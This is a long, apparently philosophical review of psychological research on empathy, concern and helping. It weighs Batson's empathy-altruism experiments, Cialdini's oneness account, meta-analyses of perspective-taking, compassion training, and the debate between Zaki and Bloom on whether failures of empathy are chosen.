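Averaging many studies of mixed tasks can make two networks appear active together even if no single study activated both. Maliske and colleagues tested this by checking which regions tended to be active in the same studies. In the mixed tasks, 35% to 55% of the activity lay in the network associated with perspective-taking and 11% to 16% in the salience network, depending on the region they started from. In the cognitive tasks, 61% to 82% lay in the perspective-taking network. The two networks therefore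 seem to work together when a task involves both thoughts and feelings, though the method can't show which influences the other.

### What this means for motivation

If the two abilities are separate, a person can understand someone's suffering without sharing it. That would remove one possible objection to rationalism, that people must share others' feelings to understand them well enough to act for their sake. It wouldn't show that such understanding moves anyone to act, since a con man can also understand people's feelings without sharing them.

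The separability of sharing and understanding in adults also does not refute the claim that sharing is necessary for moral *development*. One ability can help another develop in childhood even if the two are independent in adulthood.

Brain scans of people making generous choices have not settled the matter either. *The bright and dark sides of egoism* (Weiß, Iotzov and colleagues, 2022) describes a meta-analysis in which altruistic decisions, unlike decisions based on cooperation or fairness, involved the anterior insula and a nearby part of the cingulate. It also describes studies in which generosity was associated with activity in the temporoparietal junction. Both networks therefore have some connection with generosity, but neither result shows what the person was trying to achieve.

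Brain research may eventually distinguish motives that produce the same behaviour. Weiß and colleagues cite experiments in which empathy and the wish to return a favour led to generous choices about equally often, but with different patterns of connection between brain regions. They consider the evidence on egoism and empathy inconclusive because most of it compares separate experiments, whose tasks may differ as much as the motives.

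Damage to a region could also make people less willing to empathise without making them less able to. Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026) study patients to investigate this possibility in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* Neither network is clearly responsible for concern. A nurse's anterior insula might be equally active whether she was about to sit down with the frightened daughter or ask a colleague to swap patients.

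## Whether sharing or understanding makes people help

Since around 1980, Batson has defended what he calls the empathy-altruism hypothesis with experiments that test what moves people to help by letting them choose between helping someone and walking away. In *Evidence for Altruism*, Batson and Shaw (1991) state the hypothesis as the claim that empathic emotion gives people a motive whose ultimate goal is to benefit the person they feel it for. By "empathic emotion" they mean concern, so the hypothesis is a version of the view that concern moves people to act. It allows for other causes of helping, and Batson accepts that much of the helping by children and other primates probably has nothing to do with empathy.

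### Elaine and the electric shocks

Batson, Duncan and colleagues (1981), in *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?*, asked 44 female students to watch another student, Elaine, over what seemed to be live video. Elaine was supposedly receiving a series of electric shocks, and she was plainly finding them hard to bear. After two rounds she explained that as a child she had fallen from a horse onto an electric fence. The participant then had the chance to take the remaining shocks in Elaine's place. (Elaine was an actress, and nobody received any shocks.)

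The experimenters varied two things. Half the participants had read that Elaine's values and interests were much like their own, and the other half had read that she was very different. Batson expected the similarity to make participants more concerned about her. Some participants also knew they could leave after the first two rounds, while the rest would have to watch Elaine receive all the shocks unless they took her place.

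If people help only to end their own distress at what they see, we would expect them to leave whenever leaving is easy, however concerned they are. But if concern makes them want Elaine to be all right, leaving won't achieve that, because she will still be receiving shocks after they have gone.

| Condition | Prediction if people help only to relieve their own distress | Prediction if concern is altruistic | Number who helped |
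|---|---|---|---|
| Less concern, easy escape | Few help | Few help | 2 of 11 (18%) |
| Less concern, difficult escape | Many help | Many help | 7 of 11 (64%) |
| More concern, easy escape | Few help | Many help | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| More concern, difficult escape | Many help | Many help | 9 of 11 (82%) |

The two theories' predictions differ only for concerned people who can easily leave. In that group, 10 out of 11 stayed to help. The group is very small, but that is far more than the "few" predicted by one of the theories.

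Similarity is a rather indirect way to make someone concerned, so in a second experiment Batson and colleagues tried to separate concern from distress within the same situation. All 48 women took a placebo capsule. Some expected it to make them uneasy, so they could blame it for any distress they felt and would regard their reaction to Elaine as mainly concern. Others expected it to make them feel warm and sensitive, so they would regard their reaction to her as mainly distress. Among the women who felt mainly distress, 33% helped when escape was easy and 75% when it was difficult. Among those who felt mainly concern, 83% helped when escape was easy and 58% when it was difficult. Neither theory predicts this fall, but it amounts to three people.

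These results count against the simplest reason for thinking that shared feeling makes people help, which is that sharing someone's pain hurts and people want to stop hurting. Someone who wanted only to stop hurting could have gone home. The results don't count against Hume or Denham, who think that sharing a feeling can turn into concern for the other person. The women who thought that Elaine was like them may well have felt more of her pain too.

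### Imagining Carol

In most of his later experiments, Batson used perspective-taking to produce concern. Toi and Batson (1982) played students a radio interview with Carol, who had broken both legs in a car accident and was falling behind in her psychology course. They told half the students to imagine how Carol felt and the other half to stay objective, then gave them all a chance to help her catch up. Students could easily avoid Carol if she was going to study at home, but not if she was about to return to their own class in a wheelchair. Among students told to stay objective, 33% helped when avoiding her was easy and 76% when it was difficult. Among those told to imagine her feelings, 71% and 81% helped.

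The pattern is the same as with Elaine. But imagining how Carol feels could affect a listener in at least three ways: it could make her feel some of Carol's misery, make her concerned about Carol, or help her see how much Carol needs the notes. A rationalist can say that the listener helped because she now understood the situation and judged that she ought to. Batson attributes the helping to concern because listeners who imagined Carol's feelings also described themselves as more sympathetic and compassionate. The escape conditions are a good test of what people are aiming at, but a much poorer test of whether sharing, understanding or concern gave them that aim.

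### Guilt, joy and disapproval

Leaving the room doesn't get rid of guilt, so concerned people in Batson's experiments might have helped because they expected to feel especially bad if they didn't. In-Mind's *Altruism* gives the similar example of a soldier who dives on a grenade to save his comrades. He may have wanted to escape the shame of letting them die, or hoped for admiration or a reward in the afterlife.

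Over the following decade, Batson and his colleagues tested these explanations one at a time, including guilt, shame, sadness, fear of disapproval and the joy of seeing someone recover. To test joy, for example, they varied whether helpers would find out that the person's situation had improved. People who help for that joy should be less willing to help if they will never hear the outcome, but participants who felt concern for the person did not show this pattern.

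Joy at someone's recovery is also weak evidence of selfishness. Weiß and colleagues describe a study in which a reward region of the brain, the ventral striatum, responded when participants saw money go to a charity, much as it did when they received money themselves. It responded more strongly if they had chosen to give. Weiß and colleagues class giving for the sake of this "warm glow" as egoistic, which seems right. But people usually feel pleased when they get what they want, including when they want someone else to be better off, so feeling pleasure doesn't show that they acted in order to feel it.

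The tests are old and small, and at least one has replicated only in part. In 1986 Fultz and colleagues reported that people who imagined a stranger's feelings helped her more, even when nobody would know whether they had. In a preregistered replication with 280 undergraduates, neither the instructions to imagine the stranger's feelings nor the chance of disapproval significantly affected helping. Participants who reported more concern did help more, but this is a correlation, and they may have been kinder people to begin with.

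### Seeing oneself in the other

A more serious rival account came from Robert Cialdini, a social psychologist who had long defended selfish explanations of helping. In *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship*, Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997) argue that ruling out guilt in one experiment and sadness in another doesn't rule out selfishness, because different selfish motives may be active in different situations. They also propose a motive that Batson had not tested, which they call "oneness". When we take another person's perspective or feel close to them, they suggest, we start to see part of ourselves in that person, so helping them is partly helping ourselves.

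In each of their three studies, students described a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative, imagined this person in trouble, and said how much they would do to help. In the first study, which had 90 participants, the person had just lost his or her apartment. The options ranged from doing nothing to letting the person move in rent-free, and included handing over an apartment guide. Participants rated their concern, distress and sadness. For the oneness measure, they looked at seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles and chose the pair that best represented their relationship with the person. They also rated how much they would use "we" for the two of them.

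Willingness to help correlated .45 with concern and .76 with oneness. Concern still predicted helping after Cialdini and colleagues controlled for distress and sadness, as Batson would expect. But once they also controlled for oneness, concern on its own explained less than half a per cent of the variation in helping, while oneness explained 30%. They found the same pattern when 74 other students imagined that the person had died and left two children without a home, and again in a third study with 263 students, even when the person only needed to find a phone.

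The result is consistent, but the oneness measure seems to largely capture how close two people are. A student thinking of her brother will choose overlapping circles and will also say she would let him sleep on her sofa. She may say so because she loves him, because he once did the same for her, or because their parents would be furious if she refused. All of these reasons go with closeness, so it's not surprising that the circles predict her answer better than a rating of how tender she feels at that moment. All the helping was also imaginary, so she didn't have to give anything up.

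Even if oneness does cause helping, it may not be selfish. Cialdini and colleagues say that only identities merge, and that nobody confuses her own body or circumstances with another person's. So the student knows that her brother, not she, has nowhere to sleep and will benefit from the sofa. They also point out that closeness and similarity are signs of shared genes, which evolution would lead us to protect. That might explain why she cares about her brother, but she isn't trying to protect her genes.

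Batson (1997) reported two experiments in *Is Empathy-Induced Helping Due to Self-Other Merging*. Participants heard about a young woman in need and either imagined her feelings or stayed objective. She was described as a student at either their own university or a rival one. Those who imagined her feelings were more willing to help, whichever university she attended, and none of three measures of self-other merging explained this.

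*Does Empathy Lead to Anything More Than Superficial Helping*, from Cialdini's side, objects that Batson had not measured the selfish alternatives properly or removed all of them at once, and concludes that concern alone leads at best to superficial helping. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the women who volunteered to take Elaine's electric shocks, although they thought she was like them and so also had reason to see themselves in her. Otherwise the two sets of studies may not conflict very much. Batson's participants were all responding to a stranger, with whom they probably felt little oneness, while Cialdini's were responding to anyone from a stranger to a sibling. Closeness could explain why people do more for a brother than for a stranger, and concern could explain why they help the stranger at all.

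Neither side claims that sharing feelings is enough to make people help. Cialdini's explanation is similar to Hume's point about resemblance and kinship, but seeing oneself in a friend is different from feeling what the friend feels.

### Imagining oneself and imagining the other

Batson, Early and Salvarani compared imagine-self with imagine-other instructions in 1997, using another radio interview. Both groups reported more concern than participants who stayed objective. *Empathy is not so perfect!* reports that imagine-self, unlike imagine-other, also tends to cause personal distress, possibly because we feel more involved when we picture ourselves in trouble. Distress leads people to leave if they can, so a nurse who wants to help her patient should probably imagine how the patient feels.

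The difference in *concern* is less clear. *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane, 2020) combined 19 comparisons and found that imagine-other produced slightly more concern than imagine-self (g = 0.12). The statistic g is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, and people usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Most of the paper's corrections for publication bias brought the difference even closer to zero. In the 1997 experiment, which had 20 people in each group, the imagine-self group reported more concern than the imagine-other group.

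The instructions may partly explain this. As McAuliffe and colleagues quote them, the imagine-self instructions first ask listeners to imagine how they themselves would feel, then to concentrate on how the person in the interview feels. Unless that is a copying error, the imagine-self group was partly imagining Carol's feelings as well as their own. In any case, people who imagine themselves in Carol's place presumably still remember that she is the one in the wheelchair.

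### Whether perspective-taking raises concern at all

Nearly all of these experiments compare people who imagine someone's feelings with people who try to stay objective. If the first group reports more concern, perspective-taking may have raised it, or trying to be objective may have lowered it. To find out which, researchers need a third group with no special instructions. McAuliffe and colleagues looked for experiments that had one. They collected 177 comparisons from 85 papers, many of them unpublished.

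People who imagined the other person's feelings reported hardly more concern than people who received no instructions (g = 0.08, 95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.17). People who tried to stay objective reported clearly less concern than those without instructions (g = 0.45). The average person without instructions reported more concern than about two-thirds of the people who were trying to be objective. Most people seem to become concerned when they hear about someone like Carol, unless they try not to.

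Their corrections for bias mostly support this, though with some uncertainty. In the 107 comparisons between imagining and staying objective, the average difference was 0.68, but 84% of the results were statistically significant, which is too many for experiments of that size, so some researchers had probably left disappointing results unpublished. Depending on the correction method, the true difference could be from 0.05 to 0.68. McAuliffe and colleagues think a medium-sized effect is most likely. The 13 comparisons between no instructions and staying objective showed no such excess, and the corrected estimates ranged only from 0.36 to 0.53.

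All this evidence consists of what people say about their feelings. If the experimenter tells a participant to stay detached, she may be reluctant to tick "compassionate" even if she feels it. She may also conclude that the experimenter doesn't expect her to help. Both would make Batson's objective groups look less caring than they were.

The meta-analysis changes what Batson's experiments show about perspective-taking more than what they show about altruism. Concerned people still tended to help even when they could easily have left. But the listeners who imagined Carol's feelings were probably reacting much as anyone would, and the unusual listeners were those who tried not to imagine them. McAuliffe and colleagues infer that encouraging people to take others' perspectives may do little to increase helping. They suggest persuading people that their help will make a difference, or reasoning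 with them about their obligations, which is closer to what a rationalist would recommend.

Perspective-taking may still be necessary for concern. People given no instructions may take the other person's perspective anyway, and instructions to be objective would then lower concern by stopping them. McAuliffe and colleagues consider this possible, and they cite evidence that a distracting mental task weakens empathic responses, as it would if empathy took some effort. They also point out that nearly everyone in these experiments was a student hearing about one deserving person. Deliberate perspective-taking might raise concern more among people who are less easily moved, or for victims who are harder to like. In a few of the experiments, imagining the other person's feelings raised concern mainly among participants who scored low on agreeableness or on concern in general.

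### Training people to share and training people to care

Telling people how to listen to a radio interview is a weak intervention, whereas training can last for days or weeks. The psychologists Olga Klimecki and Tania Singer, who led the experiment with couples, tried to train shared feeling and compassion separately. In *Differential pattern of functional brain plasticity after compassion and empathy training* (2014), they and their colleagues first trained volunteers to share other people's suffering, then trained the same group in compassion, using meditation exercises that cultivate warm wishes for others. A control group practised memory techniques. Before and after each stage, everyone watched videos of people suffering.

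After the empathy training, the volunteers felt worse when they watched the videos, and their anterior insula and midcingulate cortex were more active. After the compassion training, their negative feelings returned to roughly their starting level and they reported more positive ones. Activity increased in different brain regions, including the ventral striatum and the medial orbitofrontal cortex, which are associated with reward and affiliation. These results are some of the best evidence that feeling someone's pain and caring about that person are different states. They also support Bloom's claim that people can cultivate compassion without feeling more of other people's pain.

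The main problem with using this study to settle what makes people help is that it compared feelings and brain activity, and did not measure whether anyone helped. The compassion training also always came second, so some of the improvement could be due to practice, or to the volunteers getting used to distressing videos. And because only a few dozen people took part, the brain results are less certain than the brain images make them look.

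In 2011, Leiberg, Klimecki and Singer measured helping with a computer treasure hunt in which participants could open gates for other players who were stuck. People who had trained in compassion helped more than people who had trained their memory. This shows at most that compassion training works better than memory training. It can't show that compassion works better than affective empathy, because nobody in the experiment had trained in sharing feelings.

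McAuliffe and colleagues cite several studies in which compassion training increased concern and helping, but also later work suggesting that the benefits may disappear when the control group does something equally engaging. Participants who have spent a week wishing strangers well can also easily guess that the researchers hope to see them help more. For now, the training studies only weakly support the view that concern makes people help.

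### Who gives

Researchers can also measure how empathic people are in general and see who gives. In pooled results, charitable giving correlates at about .27 with emotional empathy, .20 with cognitive empathy and .09 with personal distress. "Emotional empathy" usually covers both sharing and concern, so the first figure doesn't show which of them matters. Jordan, Amir and Bloom measured the two separately and found that concern predicted donations to charity, while feeling what others feel either did not predict donations or predicted smaller ones, according to *Do Empathic Individuals Behave More Prosocially?* (Schaefer, Kühnel and colleagues, 2021).

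Concern is also a better predictor of giving money than perspective-taking is. In the experiment in *Perspective-taking with affected others to promote climate change mitigation*, people who scored higher on Davis's concern scale were more likely to donate, sign a petition and approve of climate policies. Those who scored higher on perspective-taking were more likely to sign and approve, but not to donate. This analysis was exploratory, so the difference could be chance. *The Relationship between Empathy and Charitable Giving* (Anderson, Wondrash and Martingano, 2025) found something similar in two studies with 285 and 192 participants. Concern predicted how much people intended to give, but perspective-taking and the ability to recognise emotions did not. Concern did not predict intended giving to political and religious charities, perhaps because people give to these out of loyalty or conviction.

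Schaefer and colleagues found the opposite for concern. They scanned 41 people playing the dictator game, in which one player divides money and the other has to accept the result. In each of 60 rounds, the participant chose between two ways of dividing €15 with a stranger, such as keeping €7.80 or €7.20. People chose the generous option about half the time, but those who scored higher on concern chose it less often (a correlation of −.40), as did those who scored higher on personal distress (−.32). Neither score was related to how much people gave away overall.

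The study had 38 usable participants, so this surprising correlation may well not replicate. The game is also an odd test of concern, because the stranger wasn't in any trouble. That would explain why concern didn't make people more generous, but not why it seemed to make them less generous. The right temporoparietal junction was more active during generous choices, which may mean people were thinking about the other player. But participants who scored higher on perspective-taking weren't significantly more generous.

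Scores like these can't show what causes what. *Empathy and Prosocial Learning* re-examines a finding that people who often imagine what others are feeling learn faster how to earn rewards for other people. It reports evidence of a correlation but not of causation. *Empathy and helping* (Kang, Mesquiti and colleagues, 2025) suggests one way the scores could be connected to behaviour. People who scored higher on concern or perspective-taking tended to have more positive feelings in response to someone's suffering, and those feelings were associated with helping. This fits the warmth that volunteers reported after compassion training, but is hard to reconcile with the idea that people help because they share the sufferer's pain.

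Distress can still lead people to give money for a time. Weiß and colleagues cite research on donors after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Those who gave immediately most often mentioned their own distress, while a year later the most common reason for giving was to relieve the suffering of others. The attacks were on every television channel, so the first donors could not escape by leaving the room, much like the participants who had to keep watching Elaine.

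Some people give a great deal because they have thought about it. Good Good Good's *No more 'heart vs. head'* describes research comparing organ donors with effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can. The organ donors scored higher on empathy and the effective altruists on reflective reasoning. Across all participants, those who scored higher on either tended to care more about distant strangers and about helping as many people as possible. The organ donors were also at least as likely as average adults to favour causes that save the most lives, which would be surprising if empathy worked only as Bloom's spotlight. The effective altruists give rationalists some support, although a Humean would ask whether reasoning made them want to help strangers or only helped them work out how.

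## Whether failures of empathy are limits or choices

People who feel concern for someone are more likely to help that person, but they may do so at the expense of others who need help more. In *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (Batson et al., 1995), students listened to an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was on a charity's waiting list. The students could move her into a group that would get help immediately, although other children had a stronger claim. About three-quarters of those who imagined how she felt moved her up, compared with about a third of those who tried to listen objectively.

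In the other experiment, participants assigned workers to tasks, and those who felt for one worker were more likely to favour that worker. They still agreed with the other participants that favouritism was less fair and less moral, so their concern seems to have affected their choices but not their moral judgments.

Batson aroused concern in his participants, so these results are as much a problem for the compassion Bloom defends as for shared feeling. The results may also be close to how people usually behave, since most listeners in McAuliffe and colleagues' data became concerned without any instructions.

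The evidence is weaker for the identifiable victim effect, the preference for one named child over many statistical victims that Bloom blames on empathy. Zaki, in *Empathy Is a Moral Force*, repeats Bloom's example of Baby Jessica, who was trapped in a well and received hundreds of thousands of dollars from strangers. In the best-known experiment (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007), people who had just earned $5 gave an average of $2.38 after reading about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, but only $1.14 after reading statistics about hunger in Africa. A 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley found an average correlation of just .05. In 2023 Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the Rokia experiment with about 1,000 people and found no effect. Cases like Baby Jessica's do happen, but ordinary donors may be less drawn to a single victim than Bloom supposes.

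Brain responses to pain also depend on who is suffering. In 2006 Singer and colleagues had 32 people play a money game with two actors, one of whom played unfairly, and then scanned the participants while the actors received painful shocks. Men responded much less to the unfair player's pain than to the fair player's, while women showed little difference. In 2010 Hein and colleagues scanned 16 football fans and found less activity in the anterior insula when a rival fan was in pain than when a fan of their own team was. Those who responded more strongly to their own side's pain were more willing to take some of it themselves. Both studies are small. The insula also responds to many things that matter to people, so a fan may have shared less of his rival's pain or paid less attention to it.

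When a fan doesn't feel for his rival, the reason may be that empathy, like memory, has limits people can do little about, or that he could feel for him but doesn't want to.

### Motives for and against empathy

Jamil Zaki, a psychologist at Stanford, sees failures of empathy as choices. In *Empathy: A Motivated Account*, Zaki (2014) notes that empathy often seems automatic, as when Adam Smith's crowd writhes and twists while watching a man on a slack rope. Yet it can vanish as soon as people notice that someone supports a rival team. Zaki explains this by arguing that people turn their empathy up or down, knowingly or not, because of what they stand to gain or lose from it. Psychologists call this motivated empathy.

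He gives three reasons for avoiding empathy. Sharing someone's suffering hurts, may lead us to give up time or money, and makes competing against them harder. He also gives three reasons for seeking it out. Sharing someone's happiness is pleasant, empathy brings people closer together, and others think well of those who show it.

Zaki also describes three ways of regulating empathy, and a nurse who doesn't want to feel the fear of a patient's daughter could use any of them. She can choose her situation, by swapping patients with a colleague. She can direct her attention, by watching the monitor instead of the daughter's face. Or she can reappraise what she sees, by deciding that the daughter is exaggerating, or that a little fear will do her good. The same methods can increase empathy, as when people choose to watch a documentary they know will upset them.

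Some evidence suggests that people avoid situations that might make them feel empathy. Pancer put an unattended charity table in a busy university walkway and found that people kept further away from it when it displayed a picture of a suffering child than when it displayed a picture of a healthy child. Other researchers found that people prone to personal distress avoided volunteering with disfigured patients or victims of sexual assault. Empathy also appears to increase when people have more reason to want it. Lonely people pay closer attention to what others are feeling, and people who think that empathy is common among their peers act more empathically, even towards outsiders. Zaki, Schumann and Dweck found that people who believe empathy can grow are more willing to try to empathise when it is difficult.

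Zaki sorts the evidence into a grid of six motives and three methods of regulating empathy. Some combinations have thirty or more studies, while others have almost none.

A more serious problem is that the motives needn't be conscious and can operate before any feeling begins. Zaki cites studies in which brain responses to an outsider's pain were weaker after 200 milliseconds, and doctors' responses to pictures of needles piercing people were weaker after 110. Nobody makes a deliberate decision that quickly. Zaki could say that doctors have a goal of staying calm, which has become automatic with practice, but they may just have got used to needles. If an unconscious motive can explain any loss of empathy, the theory is very hard to test.

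A better test is whether changing people's incentives changes how much they empathise. Even then, a bias that responds to incentives may not have been a choice. People would probably remember more words from a list if someone paid them for each one, but we don't usually conclude that they choose to forget words when they aren't paid.

### The Empathy Selection Task

Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues (2019), in *Empathy Is Hard Work*, designed a task to measure whether people avoid empathy when it costs them neither time nor money. In the basic version, each trial goes as follows:

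1. The participant chooses between two decks of cards on a screen, one for feeling and one for describing.
2. A photograph of a person appears, such as a child refugee.
3. If she chose the feeling deck, she tries to feel what the child is feeling and writes a sentence about the child's experiences and feelings. If she chose the describing deck, she writes a sentence about the child's age and gender.
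4. She can't submit her sentence until ten seconds have passed, so she gains little time by choosing the easier deck.

She does this 40 times and may switch decks whenever she likes. Afterwards she rates how much effort each deck took, how unpleasant it was and how well she did. Nobody asks her to help the people in the photographs.

Across 11 studies with 1,204 participants, people chose the feeling deck 35.5% of the time on average, with study averages ranging from 22% to 41%. The odds of choosing it fell by about 2% per trial, which would reduce them by more than half over 40 trials.

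When Cameron and colleagues used smiling faces as well as angry or sad ones, people avoided both about equally, so reluctance to share a refugee's misery doesn't seem to explain the avoidance. Participants may also have avoided empathy because it's harder to write about someone's feelings than about his age. To test this, two studies required three words for the person's emotion in both decks, and only the feeling deck also required participants to share it. They still chose the feeling deck only 41% and 38% of the time. In two other studies, participants chose between judging how a picture made them feel and how it would make someone else feel. They chose the other person 30% and 34% of the time, although this may be because people are surer of their own feelings. This choice also tests perspective-taking more than affective empathy.

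Cameron and colleagues conclude that people avoid empathy because it takes mental effort. Participants rated empathising as more effortful and more unpleasant than describing a person, and thought they were worse at it. Those who found it especially effortful chose it less often (a correlation of −.23), while those who thought they were good at it chose it more often (.39). In one study with imaginary payments, people said on average that they would accept $1.61 for describing a person instead of $2 for empathising.

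Cameron and colleagues ran two experiments with false feedback to test whether people's beliefs about their skill at empathy affect how often they choose it. During practice, the researchers told some participants that they had been right about every person's feelings and were better at empathy than 95% of people. They told others that they had been right only half the time and were better than 50%. Participants who thought they were average chose empathy in 22% of trials in the first experiment and 33% in the second. Those who thought they were excellent chose it in 48% and 51%.

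This is a large effect, and it shows that the avoidance isn't fixed. However, participants who heard that they were excellent at empathy also heard that they were average at describing, so they may simply have preferred the task they thought they were good at. The rate of about 50% is also what we would expect if people had no preference on average, so praise stopped them from avoiding empathy but didn't make them seek it out.

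In the last study, participants chose between a deck that involved three seconds of empathy and one that involved ten. They chose the longer one in 38% of trials. Cameron and colleagues take this as further evidence that empathy is effortful, and participants did rate the longer deck as more effortful. But these online workers may also have chosen the shorter deck to finish sooner.

Felt effort doesn't always predict choice. In a smaller study that included brain-injured patients, Scheffer and colleagues found no significant correlation between people's ratings of the decks and how often they chose empathy. The choice also depends on context. In one of Cameron and colleagues' supplementary studies, participants read short descriptions of good and bad events instead of looking at faces. They preferred to empathise, and thought they were better at it than at staying objective. Refusing forty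 times in a row to empathise with a stranger in a photograph is quite different from ignoring a frightened woman in the same room, because it's hard to know what the stranger is feeling and guessing doesn't help him.

### Choosing whom to feel for

The task shows that people often avoid empathy, but Bloom objects that they feel it for the wrong people. If motives explain that bias, we would expect people to avoid the deck that asks them to feel empathy more often when the person belongs to a group they look down on.

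*Are Observers Differentially Motivated to Empathize with Stigmatized Targets?* (Vanbeneden, Woltin and Yzerbyt, 2024) tested this in four preregistered experiments with 719 people. The experiments compared groups often seen as both cold and incompetent, such as drug addicts and welfare recipients, with groups with better reputations, such as teachers and athletes. In the three experiments that offered a choice, people again avoided empathy. The odds against choosing it were more than two to one in the first two and more than four to one in the third.

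But people did not avoid it more for the stigmatised groups. In the third experiment they chose to feel for them slightly *more* often than for the others. Nor did they find it more effortful to empathise with them. (In the second experiment, they didn't find feeling more effortful than describing for either group, yet they still avoided it.)

Vanbeneden and colleagues suggest that participants may have wanted to appear unprejudiced. This is plausible, and it would support Zaki, since social approval is one of the motives in his account. But they note that the results were much the same for participants who saw only one kind of group, who would have found it harder to guess the purpose of the experiment.

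Another possibility is that people avoid the homeless because they expect to be asked for help, which could not happen in this task. Or the bias may affect attention and appraisal after people have entered a situation, whereas the task mainly measures which situations they choose. Zaki's account allows for both, but it also gave good reason to expect the bias here, and the bias did not appear. The task is therefore better evidence that people avoid empathy in general than that they choose to be biased.

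Moche, Noryd and colleagues (2025), in *To empathize with a group or an individual?*, gave 296 participants 20 trials with photographs of one person and 20 with photographs of several. Participants chose to empathise with individuals 34% of the time, much as in the earlier studies, but with groups 53% of the time. They rated feeling as more effortful than describing in both cases, so effort alone can't explain the choice.

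This probably isn't a reversal of the identifiable victim effect, since nobody in the photographs was in need. The individuals appeared in headshots with neutral expressions, while the group photographs showed whole bodies and more varied expressions, which gave participants more clues about how people felt. A group is also harder to describe in three words than one face, so the describing deck may have been less appealing.

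Bloom recommends compassion partly because he thinks it is less exhausting than sharing other people's pain, and Klimecki and Singer's training study gives him some support. But Scheffer, Cameron and Inzlicht (2021), in *Caring is Costly*, found that people avoid compassion too. According to *Pandora's Box*, a short article about the research, the studies had between 62 and 215 participants each, who chose among decks of cards for compassion, empathy and objective description. When they could choose only between compassion and empathy, they chose empathy more often. They also rated compassion as more mentally taxing than empathy or detachment.

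People avoided compassion less for those close to them, the same bias Bloom finds in empathy. The final study used more detailed and moving pleas for help. Its participants wanted to avoid feeling compassion, but no more than they wanted to avoid staying detached. Perhaps warm feelings for strangers come easily only after training, in which case Bloom has to explain why people would choose to train.

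### Whether this answers Bloom

Zaki accepts much of what Bloom says about bias in empathy and agrees that governments should aim to do the most good for the most people, but he denies that the bias is "baked in". *Empathy at the Gates* similarly argues that it may be premature to discard empathy if its biases come from incentives, which can change. If a fan feels little for an injured rival because he doesn't want to, he might feel more if someone persuaded him to want to.

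But something has to make the fan want to empathize with the rival. Empathy with the rival can't do that, because he lacks it. Feeling for the rival's mother might, but if he didn't feel for her either, something would have to make him want to, and so on. Eventually the motive has to come from something other than chosen empathy. Zaki's three motives don't clearly help, because they are just as likely to make the fan more biased. Sharing his own side's joy is more pleasant, he wants to be close to his friends, and they may not admire him for weeping over a rival. To correct the bias, he needs a motive such as a sense of fairness or concern for anyone who is hurt.

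*Empathy Regulation in Clinical Science* (Nook and Zaki, 2026) argues that therapists should share their clients' feelings less in some treatments and more in others. In exposure therapy, clients confront what they fear, and a therapist who shares too much of that fear may reassure them when they need to learn that they can cope. In motivational interviewing, the therapist should share more. To decide which is appropriate, a therapist has to want to help the client and consider what will help, because she can't tell from how strongly she feels.

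Bloom can therefore say that Zaki has conceded the main point, because concern or principle decides whom to empathise with, and if either is strong enough to make someone empathise, it may be strong enough to make him help directly. Bloom can also say that some limits have nothing to do with motives. Moche and colleagues mention Cameron and Payne's proposal that people turn down their emotions when there are many victims because they expect to be overwhelmed, though they also cite later work against it. If the proposal is right, people could feel more for eight victims than they do now, but no amount of motivation would let them do the same for Bloom's million.

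Zaki has a good reply to the point about helping directly. A motive may be strong enough to start something but too weak to finish it. At the end of a night shift, a nurse's sense of duty may not be enough to make her patient and kind for an hour, but it may get her to sit down and ask the daughter what she is afraid of. After hearing the answer, the nurse may *want* to stay. People often use one motive to create another, as when someone joins a running club because he knows he wouldn't run on his own. Zaki also cites evidence that distraction impairs moral judgements based on the greatest good, and suggests that it affects emotions less. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) also treats reasoning and empathy as complementary.

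He can add that reasoning faces the same regress, since reasoning about a million strangers also takes effort, and someone has to want to do it. The same is true of compassion, if people avoid it as much as Scheffer, Cameron and Inzlicht found. Empathy also doesn't always have to be chosen. The daughter's fear may affect the nurse before she can do anything about it, and this might be what first makes her care about frightened relatives in general. The regress would then end in a feeling, though she would still have to recognise that other people's relatives are frightened too.

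Bloom is right that we cannot use empathy to decide whose feelings ought to count, and Zaki seems right that people have some control over whom they empathise with. They disagree about how much shared feeling adds once someone has decided whom to help. Zaki cites research in which volunteering was associated with a longer life in older adults only if they volunteered to help others, and in which people felt closer to helpers who showed empathy. A patient may well want her nurse to feel something. But the volunteers' motives sound more like concern than shared feeling, and a longer life benefits the helper.

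The Empathy Selection Task provides only a little evidence on this point. In the study that compared three seconds of empathy with ten, people who chose the longer time more often also said they would give more to Save the Children (a correlation of .32). The donations were hypothetical, and people who already cared about refugee children may have been more willing both to give and to keep looking at the children's faces.

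## What people who lack one capacity show

People who could understand other people's feelings but not share them, or the reverse, might show which capacity morality depends on, so philosophers and psychologists have often compared psychopaths with autistic people. Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include callousness, lack of remorse and antisocial behaviour. Autism is a developmental condition that affects how people communicate, and many autistic people have trouble working out what others think.

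The usual picture of a psychopath is someone like a con man who knows what his victim fears and uses this to rob her. The American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley did much to create this picture in *The Mask of Sanity* (1941). He compared the psychopath's detachment from other people's feelings to colour blindness. By contrast, many autistic people who find others hard to read are scrupulously honest and get upset when they learn they have hurt someone. If both descriptions are right, morality seems to depend on something that autistic people have and psychopaths lack.

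### What Blair and Kennett conclude

The psychologist James Blair thinks that psychopaths lack a feeling. In 1995 he proposed that people have a mechanism that stops them attacking when a victim shows distress, much as many animals stop fighting when an opponent submits. A boy who hits his sister sees her cry, which he finds unpleasant. After this happens often enough, the thought of hitting her becomes unpleasant too, and he comes to see hitting as wrong whether or not there is a rule against it. Hoffman's account is similar, but Blair's doesn't require the boy to think about what his sister feels or to have a feeling that resembles hers.

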